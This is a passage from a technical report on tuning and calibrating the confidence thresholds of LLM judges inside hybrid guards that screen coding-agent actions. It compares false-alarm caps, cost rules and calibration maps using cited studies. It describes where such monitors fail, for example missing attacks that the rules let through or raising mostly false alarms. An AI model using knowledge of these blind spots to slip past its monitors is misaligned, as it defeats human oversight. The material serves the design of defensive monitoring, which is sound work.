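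Yang used the 300 set for tuning. On that set, GPT-5.5 had the same FPR as Sonnet and missed only 1.7% of dangerous actions, against Sonnet's 7.0%. An operator tuning on those 300 actions would have had at most four mistaken GPT-5.5 flags to learn from. They would probably have given Haiku the tight gate and GPT-5.5 the loose one, which would have been the wrong way round for the 630 set.

It is also unclear how Yang could have learned from the 300 set that GPT-5.5 needed a tighter gate. The four mistaken flags may have had unusually high confidences. Alternatively, results on the 630 set may have influenced the threshold, which would support the less favourable reading of "best operating point per dataset".

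The table contains verdicts but no confidences, so it cannot show how well calibrated the judges are. Other studies offer little evidence of a general difference in calibration between the two providers. On ffrench-Constant and colleagues' questions, GPT-5 at its standard setting and Claude Opus 4.6 had nearly the same calibration error, 6.7 and 6.9 points, while Claude Opus 4.5 had 14.1. In Hsiao's test with the plain prompt, GPT-5.2 came between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6. Neither study includes GPT-5.5.

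Yang is on firmer ground in claiming that GPT-5.5's confidence separates its good flags from its bad ones. The published accuracy of the gated guard allows a rough check, assuming that the gated test used the same GPT-5.5 verdicts:

- **Mistaken flags before the gate.** GPT-5.5 flagged 37 benign actions in the 630 set. The rules had flagged only four, so at least 33 of the judge's mistaken flags were on actions that the rules had allowed.
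- **Mistaken flags after the gate.** The gated guard got 16 verdicts wrong. Four of those were the rules' own false alarms, so at most 12 mistaken flags got through. The gate therefore stopped at least 21.
- **Useful flags after the gate.** Correct verdicts rose from 601 to 614, so at least 13 of the admitted flags corrected an error by the rules.

With no gate, the 33 mistaken flags would have outnumbered the 25 errors that the judge could have corrected, and accuracy would have been at most 94.1%, below the 95.4% of the rules alone. The gate made very little difference with Sonnet but was necessary with GPT-5.5. A suitable threshold existed for GPT-5.5 on this traffic, though nobody has shown that an operator would have found it using the 300 set.

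Other work also finds that confidence changes with the task. In the preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and Bien (2026) found that models are most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou object that a calibration score depends on the set of questions used to measure it. A guard faces easy judgments on a day of routine file edits and harder ones on a day of cloud migrations.

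*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* shows how much a false-alarm rate can change when both the model and the traffic change, although its guard compares texts and has no judge. The researchers used the same rule to set a threshold for each of two models, Luna and Sol, and neither threshold raised an alarm on the replies used to set it. On 192 legitimate replies from each model to new kinds of request, the guard flagged 15 of Luna's (7.8%) and 69 of Sol's (35.9%).

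### Other ways to measure confidence

AgentTrust's judge writes out its confidence as a number. An operator can get a judge's confidence in two other ways, each with its own scale.

One is to read the model's *log-probabilities*. A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, and it computes a probability for each possible next token before choosing one. If the judge has to answer "allow" or "block", the operator can compare the scores l that the model gives to those two words:

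**p(block) = e^l(block) / (e^l(allow) + e^l(block))**

This gives a finely graded number, so bunching on round values is not a problem. The other way is to ask the same question several times with some randomness and count how often the answers agree. This works with any model, but asking ten times takes ten calls for each action. With two possible verdicts, it also gives only six possible values, from five matching answers out of ten to all ten.

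Tian and colleagues compared the three signals on the same 350 pairs of answers. The figures are calibration errors in percentage points.

| Judge | Stated number | Agreement over ten answers | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 12.1 | 7.2 | 6.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.0 | 34.5 | not reported |
| GPT-4.1 | 26.4 | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 14.4 | not reported |
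| GPT-4o | 39.3 | 47.1 | 45.1 |

No confidence signal works best for every judge. Using agreement among repeated answers as the signal nearly doubled the calibration error for Claude Sonnet 4 but halved it for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A judge that makes the same mistake ten times in a row gets the highest agreement score, which may be what happened with the Claude and GPT models. The comparison only covers how well each signal's scale matches accuracy and doesn't include AUROC, which would matter more for a gate because an operator can correct a bad scale but not a bad ranking.

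Hsiao argues that stated confidence is now the better choice for the top proprietary models. The direct comparison covers four OpenAI models that judged the quality of summaries. On the more subjective questions, stated confidence held up better than log-probabilities for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 but did worse for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. However, the models were asked for a rating in the log-probability method and for true or false in the stated-confidence method, so the difference may come partly from the question. Four models from one company are also weak evidence for a general rule.

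In practice, the provider often makes the choice. According to Hsiao's survey of access, in which the newest model dates from March 2026:

- **Anthropic** has never offered log-probabilities for any Claude model.
- **Google** offered them for Gemini 2.5 Pro and withdrew them with Gemini 3.0 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro does not have them either.
- **OpenAI** offered them for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, with up to 20 alternatives per token, but not for o1 or GPT-5. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return them only in some configurations, with up to five alternatives.

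Five alternatives could be enough for a guard with four verdicts if each verdict is a single token. The survey does not cover GPT-5.5, the GPT-6 models or any Gemini model after 3.1 Pro, so an operator using one of those would need to send a test request to find out. Operators who run an open-weight judge on their own hardware can read the log-probabilities directly. For most proprietary judges, the realistic options are to ask the judge to state a number or to have it answer repeatedly, and switching between these methods requires a new threshold even if the model stays the same.

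### One model, several scales

Changing the prompt can have the same effect as changing the model, so it makes sense to set a separate threshold for each *judge configuration*, meaning the combination of model version, prompt, and sampling or reasoning settings.

Hsiao added a short warning to the judge's prompt. The warning began by telling the model that it had been "consistently overconfident in past evaluations". This reduced the calibration error of all ten models and spread out their scores. GPT-4.1's error fell from 11.2 points to 4.0, but its balanced accuracy barely changed (81.7% to 81.2%). An operator who monitored only accuracy would have seen no reason to change τ.

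The warning also told the models that they were especially overconfident when answering "false". A similar line about block verdicts in a guard's prompt would presumably lower the judge's confidence in the very verdicts the gate is meant to accept. If τ stayed the same, the guard could then miss more thefts even if the judge still recognised them.

Asking a judge to reason before it answers also changes the range of scores it uses. When Hsiao had the models reason freely first, eight of the ten used a narrower range than with the warning alone. Hsiao's explanation is that models reasoning freely build a case for one answer, which pushes their confidence towards the extremes. Having them argue both sides first widened the range for six of the ten but raised the calibration error of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 by about two points.

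The evidence on reasoning settings is weaker. ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran GPT-5 at low, standard and high reasoning effort and concluded from the Brier score that more effort broadly improves calibration. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. It was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high. But the Brier score also rewards accuracy. The calibration error alone was 7.8, 6.7 and 7.6 points, in the same order, and those differences are smaller than the variation between runs at low effort. Reasoning effort may still move individual scores across a threshold, since an average over 200 questions can hide such changes.

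A prompt that keeps one model well calibrated can work less well after even a minor model update. With the warning and the two-sided argument in its prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest calibration error in Hsiao's test, at 3.3 points. Sonnet 4.6 had an error of 8.1 points with the same prompt, although it was slightly more accurate. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studies a related problem in classifiers attached to a model. It counts a guard as damaged if an update at least doubles its false positives or cuts them by at least half.

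Training may explain part of this. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, rewarding only correct final answers. Across five mathematics benchmarks, its accuracy rose from 54% to 62%, but its calibration error also rose, from 10 points to 13. The same training reduced calibration error on separate tests of coding, logic and science. These confidences came from a small classifier that read the model's internal state, so confidences that a judge states itself may behave differently. If they behave similarly, an operator would have to test a more capable version of the same judge on the guard's own traffic to know whether it needs a higher or lower threshold.

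## Deciding what the threshold must achieve and collecting cases to set it on

An operator has to choose a new threshold τ for every new judge configuration, which takes a clear target and a set of labelled cases. The target could be the highest accuracy, the lowest expected loss, or the fewest misses under a cap on the false positive rate. These targets can lead to very different thresholds for the same judge.

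### Why accuracy is a poor target

Accuracy weights false alarms and misses equally. On Yang's 630 actions, gated Sonnet corrected 18 verdicts and added no false alarms. A looser gate that made the same 18 corrections but added 17 false alarms would still have beaten the rules alone on accuracy, by one verdict, while raising the false positive rate from 2.1% to 11.2%.

The best threshold for accuracy also depends on how common attacks are. When only one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a tiny rise in the false positive rate cancels everything the judge adds to accuracy, so an operator who maximised accuracy would probably switch the judge off. Comparing accuracy across samples with different shares of positive cases is generally not meaningful (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025, *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*).

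Balanced accuracy removes this dependence, but it gives a percentage point of FPR the same weight as a percentage point of FNR, however much harm each error does. The machine-learning library scikit-learn maximises it by default when tuning a threshold, although the documentation tells users to choose a metric that suits their purpose.

Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, show that balanced accuracy can hide an increase in wrong approvals. Their system checks whether a document supports a claim, first with a cheap model called Jev and then, if Jev's confidence is below a threshold, with GPT-6 Astra. It uses two models and isn't a hybrid guard. They chose the threshold for balanced accuracy and tested it on claims not used to choose it. The combined system scored 74.1%, against 73.8% for Astra alone, at a third of the cost. But it approved 19.22% of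 the unsupported claims, while Astra approved 14.14%.

The 95% interval for that gap runs from 1.5 to 9.1 percentage points, but the p-value is 0.057 after correction for the paper's 13 tests, and Do Rosario and Atef call the result "not a demonstrated separation". Some gap is unsurprising because Jev alone approved 23% of the unsupported claims and the combined system keeps most of Jev's verdicts.

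A different target would have led to a different threshold. The strictest threshold tested sent 65% of claims to Astra and approved 27 of the 198 unsupported claims, one fewer than Astra approved on its own. In 669 of 1,000 fits, optimizing for balanced accuracy instead gave a threshold that sent only 17% of claims to Astra.

Choosing judge settings by accuracy can also lead to the wrong choice. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, tested models that classify text as safe or unsafe, with and without reasoning first. Reasoning generally raised accuracy, but with the FPR held to 1%, one fine-tuned classifier caught 13.8% of unsafe texts with reasoning and 40.0% without it. Reasoning had made the classifier nearly certain of its wrong answers, so a threshold could no longer remove them.

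Those scores came from token probabilities. When the models stated their confidence as a number, as AgentTrust's judge does, reasoning helped a little, but on several datasets the models caught nothing at a 1% false positive rate.

### Pricing the two errors

An operator who can put a price on each error can derive a threshold from the prices. Let p be the probability that an action is dangerous, C_fp the cost of a false alarm and C_fn the cost of a miss. Flagging the action costs (1 − p) · C_fp on average, and letting it run costs p · C_fn. Flagging is cheaper when p · C_fn is greater than (1 − p) · C_fp, which rearranges to:

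**p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)**

The threshold is 0.5 when an interruption and a missed theft cost the same. If an interruption costs $5 of a developer's time and a missed theft costs $5,000, the threshold falls to 5/5,005, or about 0.001.

If the judge's confidence were the probability of danger, this rule would justify a τ of 0.8 only if a false alarm were four times as bad as a miss, which looks absurd. A hand-set 0.8 can still work well because stated confidence isn't that probability. Judges are often overconfident, and a confidence that is accurate on a test set full of attacks is far too high for traffic with very few.

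Flores and colleagues give the standard correction for a change in how common the positive cases are. In terms of odds, where π₀ is the share of dangerous actions in the test set and π is the share in live traffic, it is:

**live odds = test odds × [π / (1 − π)] ÷ [π₀ / (1 − π₀)]**

Suppose a flag has an 80% chance of being right, or odds of 4 to 1, on a test set where half the actions are dangerous. If one live action in 1,000 is dangerous, the odds fall to 4 to 999, a probability of 0.4%. That is still above the 0.1% cut-off, so the guard should flag the action. If a missed theft cost only $500, the cut-off would be 1% and the guard should let the action run.

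The correction assumes that only the proportions change and that dangerous actions look the same as they did in the test. An attacker who adapts to the guard breaks that assumption. The proportions also have to describe the actions that reach the gate. Dangerous actions make up 55% of Yang's 630 actions, but at most about a tenth of those the rules allowed.

*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) proves that when probabilities are calibrated, applying the cost-based threshold to them gives the best expected result of any decision that uses only the score. Flores and colleagues add that the probabilities don't have to be accurate everywhere, as long as each case falls on the correct side of the threshold.

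At a cut-off of 0.1%, the operator has to tell actions that are dangerous once in 500 times from those that are dangerous once in 2,000, which takes thousands of labelled cases. A low average calibration error is not enough, since *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) shows that a model with a lower error does not necessarily lead to better decisions.

A guard that can hold an action for review needs two cut-offs. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) derives them for medical decisions, assuming that a manual review has a fixed cost, C_rev, and is always right. Review is then the cheapest choice when p, the probability that the action is harmful, lies between C_rev/C_fn and 1 − C_rev/C_fp. If a review costs $5, a wrongly blocked action (C_fp) $50 and a missed theft (C_fn) $5,000, the guard should review actions between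 0.1% and 90% and block only those above 90%. Yang describes a single threshold τ per judge for warning, review and blocking, which makes a mistaken block as easy to trigger as a mistaken warning.

### Capping false alarms instead

The cost rule depends on C_fn, which is hard to estimate. A stolen credential might cost nothing or ruin the company, and a tenfold error in the estimate changes a small cut-off by a factor of about ten. Operators usually know much better how many interruptions their users will tolerate, so they can cap the FPR and choose the threshold with the fewest misses under that cap. Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson approach. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) adapts it to any classifier that produces a score.

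An operator could also cap the miss rate and minimise false alarms within that cap. Tong and colleagues suggest something similar for cancer diagnosis, where a missed cancer is the worse error. For a hybrid guard, benign actions are available in any quantity, but dangerous actions that get past the rules are hard to find. An operator needs at least 59 of these dangerous actions to show with 95% confidence that the judge misses fewer than 5% of them, and Yang's 630 actions contain no more than 21.

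A cap on false alarms is the more practical choice for AgentTrust's gate, but a gate that admits none of the judge's verdicts also meets the cap. The operator therefore still has to measure misses and raise the cap if there are too many.

### How much of the cap is left for the judge

The rules use up part of the cap before the judge does anything. Rearranging the equation for the total FPR gives the largest added rate that the judge can have:

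**a(τ) ≤ (cap − F) / (1 − F)**

On the 630 set, the rules flagged four of 188 benign actions, so F is 2.13%. With a cap of 3%, the added rate can be at most 0.89%. Out of 1,000 benign actions, the rules flag about 21 and the judge may flag about nine more. No threshold could meet a 2% cap, because the rules alone exceed it. A 3% cap is also impossible to meet on Yang's 189 unfamiliar actions, where the rules alone flagged 22.4% of benign ones.

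F is an estimate. The Wilson interval for four out of 188 is 0.8% to 5.3%, so the rules may already exceed a 3% cap. An operator should measure F on the deployment's own traffic before setting a budget for the judge.

The cap also needs a unit, such as actions or sessions, because a rate that seems low per action may interrupt too many sessions. If a guard has a 1% chance of flagging each benign action, independently of the others, it interrupts about 12% of harmless sessions with 13 actions and 63% of those with 100.

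### Which cases to collect

The judge can add a false alarm only on **benign actions that the rules allow**. Including benign actions that the rules flag would make the added false-alarm rate look smaller than it is. The set also needs the actions that both the rules and the judge allow, because they make up most of the rate's denominator.

Benign cases are best drawn from the deployment's own traffic, because the choice of cases can change a guard's false-alarm rate several-fold. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on two sets of harmless runs recorded from coding agents. Its judge, GPT-4.1-mini, flagged 5.6% of the 108 runs in one set and 36.4% of the 639 in the other. A guard made of 847 text patterns flagged 77.8% of the smaller set and 18.6% of the larger. The paper says the larger set was easy for the pattern guard because it came from the same templates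 used to develop the patterns. It also calls that set artificially hard for the judge, but doesn't explain why. An operator who set τ on one set could get a very different false-alarm rate on the other.

The cases should also come from many sessions. The sample-size formula of Tong and colleagues assumes independent cases, and 300 consecutive file edits from one project provide much less information than 300 independent cases.

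**The cases should be labelled without the judge's help.** If the judge's verdict decides which actions are benign, its false alarms disappear by definition. Labellers should not see the verdict either, since a confident "block" may sway them. Labels from reviews of the guard's alarms are not enough, because they cover only the actions the guard stopped.

An operator also can't assume that all past traffic was harmless. If the benign reference set includes a theft by mistake and the judge correctly flags it with 0.95 confidence, the flag looks like a false alarm. If the threshold has to avoid every false alarm in the set, it must be above 0.95, and the guard will miss similar thefts.

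The cases used to set the threshold should be separate from those used to test it, because reusing them can inflate the measured accuracy. Balanced accuracy came out at 75.8% instead of 74.1% when Do Rosario and Atef chose and scored their threshold on the same claims. Actions that helped shape the rules or the judge's prompt are unsuitable for the same reason.

**The set also needs dangerous actions.** The benign cases determine how low τ can go, but they don't measure what the guard misses at that setting. Real attacks are rare, so the operator will probably have to write most of the dangerous cases, run them through the rules and keep only those that the rules allow. The share of attacks in the set doesn't need to match the live share, because the recovered share is a proportion of dangerous actions only. If the judge catches 40 of 50 such cases, the Wilson interval for the recovered share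 is 67% to 89%. This interval applies only to attacks like the ones in the set.

Actions whose correct verdict is warn need their own count, since neither error rate covers them.

### How many benign cases are enough

A threshold that keeps the false positive rate (FPR) under the cap on the collected cases can still exceed it on new ones. Tong and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets and, for each, chose the lowest threshold that kept the observed FPR within 5%. The true FPR was within 5% for only about half of those thresholds.

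To be more certain, the operator needs a margin. The calculation that put a limit of 1.6% on AgentTrust's added rate also works in reverse. If n independent cases produce no false alarm, the operator can claim with 95% confidence that the added rate is below α when:

**n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α)**

The first column of figures below comes from this formula. The other columns use the same reasoning for tests in which the judge raises one or two false alarms.

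| Limit to certify | No false alarms | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 cases | 93 | 124 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 | 313 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 947 | 1,258 |

These numbers apply only to a threshold fixed before the test. They don't apply if an operator tries several values of τ on the same cases and keeps the one with no false alarms. Using the cases to choose a threshold requires a procedure that accounts for that selection.

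Confirming that the 0.89% budget is met takes 335 benign actions that the rules allow, with no false alarms among them. The 630 set has only 184 such actions, so AgentTrust's result of no false alarms would not be enough to certify a total FPR of 3%, even if F were known exactly.

### When most alarms are false

A small FPR can still produce mostly false alarms, because there are so many more benign actions than dangerous ones. Felicia and colleagues work this out for their judge, which caught 95.4% of rogue runs and flagged 5.6% of harmless ones. In their main test collection, 8.1% of runs are rogue, so the share of alarms that are real is:

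**0.954 × 0.081 / (0.954 × 0.081 + 0.056 × 0.919) ≈ 0.60**

For the pattern-based guard the answer is 0.089, or about one real alarm in eleven.

The 60% is probably optimistic. It uses the judge's results on the smaller set. On the larger one, the judge caught 62% of rogue runs and flagged 36.4% of harmless ones, which would make only 13% of its alarms real. The 8.1% is also a design choice by the researchers, not a measured rate of attacks. Keeping the 95.4% catch rate and varying the other two numbers shows how much they matter:

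| Share of cases that are dangerous | FPR 5.6% | FPR 1% | FPR 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.1% | 60% of alarms real | 89% | 99% |
| 1% | 15% | 49% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 9% | 49% |

In a hybrid guard, a larger share of the judge's own alarms are false than the table suggests, because the rules have already caught most of the attacks. If 100 of 100,000 actions are dangerous, then at the error rates from the 630 set, the rules miss about six attacks and the judge catches about five of those. If the judge uses its full false-alarm budget of 0.89%, it adds about 870 false alarms, so over 99% of its alarms are false. A test with no false alarms in 335 cases could not rule out a false-alarm rate just below 0.89%.

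The judge may still be worth having. It interrupts developers about 170 times for each attack it catches. At $5 per interruption, that comes to $850 per attack caught, which is worthwhile if a missed theft costs $5,000. The judge stops being worthwhile if developers get so used to false alarms that they approve real attacks.

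## Converting each judge's confidence into comparable probabilities

An operator who switches judges can convert the new judge's confidence instead of changing the threshold. For each judge configuration, the operator learns a *map*, a function that turns the judge's confidence into an estimated probability that the flagged action is dangerous. The gate then compares this probability with one shared threshold, which could come from the cost rule.

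Learning the map requires labelled cases for every judge. For a gate like AgentTrust's, these should be the judge's flags on actions that the rules allowed, because the gate tests only those verdicts. Each flag gets the label 1 if the action was dangerous and 0 if it wasn't.

### Four kinds of map

Two of the methods use log-odds. The log-odds of a confidence c are logit(c) = ln(c / (1 − c)), and the function σ turns log-odds back into a probability.

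**Temperature scaling** divides the log-odds by a single number, T:

**q = σ(logit(c) / T)**

A T above 1 moves every confidence towards 0.5, and a T below 1 moves it away. The operator chooses the T that makes the observed labels most likely. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that adjusting T alone often corrected image and text classifiers better than more complicated methods. Fitting T takes few labelled cases, but a confidence above 0.5 always stays above 0.5. If most of a judge's flags at 0.9 are false alarms, as they may well be in live traffic, no value of T can lower that confidence to the true probability, which is below 0.5.

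**Platt scaling** adds a shift, b, and uses a multiplier, a, in place of 1/T:

**q = σ(a · logit(c) + b)**

A negative b can turn 0.9 into 5%. A map with a = 1 and b = 0 changes nothing, so it can leave an already calibrated judge's confidences as they are. The method fails at two extremes. If every correct flag in the sample has a higher confidence than every false one, the best-fitting a is infinite and the map jumps from 0 to 1. If confidence is unrelated to danger, a falls to zero and every flag gets the same probability. For both Platt and temperature scaling, the operator has to replace a stated confidence of exactly 1 with something like 0.999999, because its log-odds are infinite. That arbitrary choice can matter a lot for a judge that often answers 1.

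**Histogram binning** sorts flags into bins by confidence and uses the share of flags in each bin that were dangerous as that bin's probability. It assumes nothing about how confidence relates to probability, but each bin needs enough flags of its own to give a reliable estimate. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), a guide to adjusting the confidences of a decision model called Laya, sets a minimum of ten cases per bin. Ten is still very few, since if eight of the ten flags are dangerous, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 49% to 94%.

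**Isotonic regression** finds the best-fitting series of steps that never goes down. In this invented example, the share of dangerous flags drops between 0.80 and 0.90:

| Stated confidence | Flags | Dangerous | Share | Isotonic map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 10 | 2 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.80 | 10 | 5 | 50% | 40% |
| 0.90 | 10 | 3 | 30% | 40% |
| 0.95 | 10 | 9 | 90% | 90% |

The algorithm pools the two groups that are out of order, which gives eight dangerous flags out of 20, or 40%. It repeats this until the probability never falls as confidence rises. Confidence scores of 0.80 and 0.90 then map to the same probability, so the gate can no longer treat them differently.

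Binning and isotonic regression estimate more parameters than the other two methods, and *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) warns that they overfit small samples. The evidence on which method works best is mixed. On mathematics questions, *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that isotonic regression often reduced calibration error the most, and that 50 examples already helped substantially. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026), where the score took only a few values, Platt scaling left an error of 6.0 percentage points and isotonic regression 8.8. Neither study is about guards, but with a few dozen flags, Platt scaling is probably the safer choice.

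An operator with so few cases can still test the map on cases that were not used to fit it. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) splits the labelled answers into ten parts, fits the map on nine, applies it to the tenth, and repeats this until each part has been the one left out.

Yang's 630 actions would not be enough to learn a map from Sonnet's confidence to probabilities. Sonnet flagged at most 27 of the actions that the rules allowed: the 21 dangerous ones, about two benign ones and up to four warn cases. Two false alarms on benign actions are too few to estimate how the false-alarm rate changes with confidence.

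### One threshold for two judges

Suppose judge A is underconfident and judge B is overconfident, and temperature scaling gives T = 0.5 for A and T = 2 for B. The scaling then squares A's odds and takes the square root of B's.

| Stated confidence | Judge A, mapped | Judge B, mapped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| 0.67 | **0.80** | 0.59 |
| 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| 0.94 | over 0.99 | **0.80** |

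With a shared threshold of 0.80, the gate accepts a flag from judge A at a stated confidence of 0.70 and rejects one from judge B at 0.90.

Raw thresholds of 0.67 for judge A and 0.94 for judge B would have accepted the same flags as the threshold on the mapped probabilities, because both maps are strictly increasing. All 22 Platt maps in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) were also strictly increasing. For a single judge, such a map has no advantage over a well-chosen raw threshold. It is more useful to an operator who runs several judges at once or wants to apply the cost rule, because both need numbers that mean the same thing for every judge.

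*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used separate maps for three language models that scored diagnoses on a scale with a maximum of 5. All three scored more strictly than human experts. The researchers used 330 expert evaluations to fit an isotonic map for each model and each type of score. The models then agreed much more closely, but the maps also narrowed the range of scores, because they raised the low scores and could not raise any score above 5.

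A strictly increasing map leaves the judge's ranking unchanged, so tied scores stay tied. If a judge gives 40 flags the same confidence of 0.95 and half of them are false alarms, all 40 get a mapped probability of 50%, and the gate has to accept all of them or none. Ties like these may explain why such maps changed nothing on the coarse scores in ConformalGuard, a system covered in the next section.

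Temperature scaling can separate tied cases if the judge reports a probability for every possible answer. In one group of Laya's decisions, the median confidence was 0.999, but after temperature scaling the middle 80% of cases ranged from 0.41 to 0.93. This was possible because the scaling also used the probabilities of the rejected answers, which a judge that states only one number doesn't provide.

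### How the share of attacks changes the probability

A mapped probability is only valid for the mix of cases behind it. Suppose an operator learns a map from Yang's 630 actions, of which 344 are dangerous, and a flag gets a probability of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. If only 1% of live actions are dangerous, the odds correction from the previous section gives:

**live odds = 4 × (0.01 / 0.99) ÷ (344 / 286) ≈ 0.034**

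That is a probability of about 3%. To have an 80% chance of being right in live traffic, a flag would need a mapped probability of 99.8% on the test set. A few hundred labelled cases are too few to distinguish 99.8% from 99%.

With Platt scaling, the operator can make the correction by changing b. If π₀ is the share of dangerous actions in the labelled set and π is the share in live traffic, the new value is:

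**b_live = b + logit(π) − logit(π₀)**

The rules can break the correction's assumption that only the proportions differ. They allowed at most 209 of the 630 actions, including 21 dangerous ones, and correcting for that mix would turn 80% into about 27%. But those 21 are the attacks that no pattern caught, and the judge may give them lower confidence than a command that deletes the whole disk, so the true figure could be quite different. It is better to learn the map from actions that the rules allowed and use the correction only for the remaining difference from live traffic.

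### Calibration in guard models since 2024

To compute the calibration error in its usual form, the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort n verdicts into bins by confidence and weight each bin's gap by its share of the verdicts:

**ECE = Σ (n_bin / n) · |accuracy_bin − confidence_bin|**

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, in nine open guard models that classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. The lowest average error was 14.4 percentage points on prompts and 11.4 on responses, and many of the models were overconfident.

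They then tried temperature scaling. They chose T for each guard on one set of 450 prompts and applied it to the other sets, which helped only a little. Llama-Guard's average error on prompts fell from 28.5 points to 26.3, while the error of another guard, MD-Judge, rose from 11.4 to 14.5 on responses. Choosing T on data from the same collection as the test worked better. On one set of prompts, Llama-Guard's error fell from 28.6 to 26.0 with the T from the 450 prompts, and to 19.9 with a T chosen on 100 cases from the test's own collection.

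Liu and colleagues also tested contextual calibration, which needs no labels. It measures how a guard classifies an input with no content, such as a single space, and uses the result to correct the guard's bias. It reduced the error of five of the six guards tested on prompts but increased the error of seven of the nine tested on responses.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) found a larger benefit in six general-purpose open models, tested on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. The best T ranged from 2.7 for OLMo-2-7B to 9.0 for Llama-3.1-8B, and using each model's best T reduced its calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. But Hu drew the cases for choosing and testing T from the same pool, so the result doesn't show how well a map works on new kinds of content.

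With those temperatures, a flag from OLMo needs a raw confidence of 0.977 to reach a mapped probability of 0.80, while one from Llama needs 0.999996. These raw confidences are token probabilities, which were more overconfident than the models' stated confidences. Token probabilities were less well calibrated for all six models, but they were better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. A gate would therefore do better with token probabilities, provided the operator can get them.

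### Well calibrated, but too many false alarms

Hu's results also show why a low ECE is a poor guide to false alarms. OLMo had the lowest ECE of the five models in Hu's main ranking, yet it missed 54% of harmful items. Temperature scaling reduced Llama's ECE from 36.8 points to 11.8, but Llama still flagged 85% of harmless items, because scaling doesn't change which answer a model rates as more likely. The average can also hide a large difference between harmful and harmless items. Before scaling, Llama's calibration error was 3 points on harmful items and 73 on harmless ones.

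*Safety Reconstructed* separately counts errors made with confidence above 90%, partly because ECE averages over the whole confidence range. This count is more relevant to a gate than ECE is, although it still combines false alarms with misses.

Two perfectly calibrated judges can have different false-positive rates at the same threshold. For example, two such judges might check the same 1,000 benign and 100 dangerous actions, all of which the rules allowed. At a threshold of 0.80, the gate accepts 20 flags from the first judge and 100 from the second, and in both cases the flagged actions have an average 90% probability of being dangerous. The first judge then catches 18 dangerous actions with two false alarms, and the second catches 90 with ten. Their added false-positive rates are 0.2% and 1%.

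The expected number of false alarms is the sum of 1 − q over all accepted flags, so it depends on both the number of flags the judge raises and their probabilities. An operator with a 0.5% cap would need a higher threshold for the second judge, even with perfect maps. A shared probability threshold therefore can't replace a separate check of each judge's false-positive rate.

### Reusing a map on a different task

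Operators may want to reuse a map when the agent starts a new kind of work. Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested such reuse in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, with judges that rated the correctness of answers from 0 to 1. The answers came from eight areas, including mathematics, code and summarisation. The main test used eight small open models as judges. For each judge, the researchers learned a map on 24 answers from one area and applied it to another, which gave 448 combinations of judge, source area and target area.

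They counted how often the map gave a worse Brier score than the unchanged confidence. For comparison, they learned maps from 16 labelled answers in the new area.

| Map | Made worse, learned in another area | Made worse, learned in the new area |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 13% | 9% |
| Platt scaling | 34% | 12% |
| Isotonic regression | 33% | not tested |

Afrin and Shihab emphasise the contrast between 34% and 9%, but those figures come from different methods. The new labels made little difference to temperature scaling, and its 95% intervals (2% to 26% and 0% to 24%) overlap almost completely. The labels helped Platt scaling much more, probably because its shift b depends on how often answers are right in a particular area.

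The judges also performed poorly before the improvements. Their average Brier score was 0.414, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 0.5 every time. Temperature scaling with labels from the new area lowered the average to about 0.243. Much of the gain may therefore have come from making bad judges less confident in all their answers.

A Platt map learned in one area and applied in another did more harm to better judges. For four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, it made the score worse in 55% of cases. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it worsened the average Brier score by 0.052, while a map learned from 16 new labels improved the score by the same amount. This result covers only one strong judge, with 40 answers per area, but of the 13 judges, Claude is the most similar to those Yang used.

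Afrin and Shihab also tested a method that estimates the new base rate from unlabelled confidences. It helped in a simulation where only the proportions changed. On real changes of area, it worsened the score in 49% of cases and was the only method that worsened it on average.

Unlabelled cases can't guarantee a good map from confidence to probability. Suppose a judge gives the same confidence to every answer in two new areas, and the answers look the same too, but 25% are right in one area and 75% in the other. Without labels, the operator can't tell the areas apart and has to use the same estimate for both. Any estimate will be wrong by at least 25 percentage points in at least one of them.

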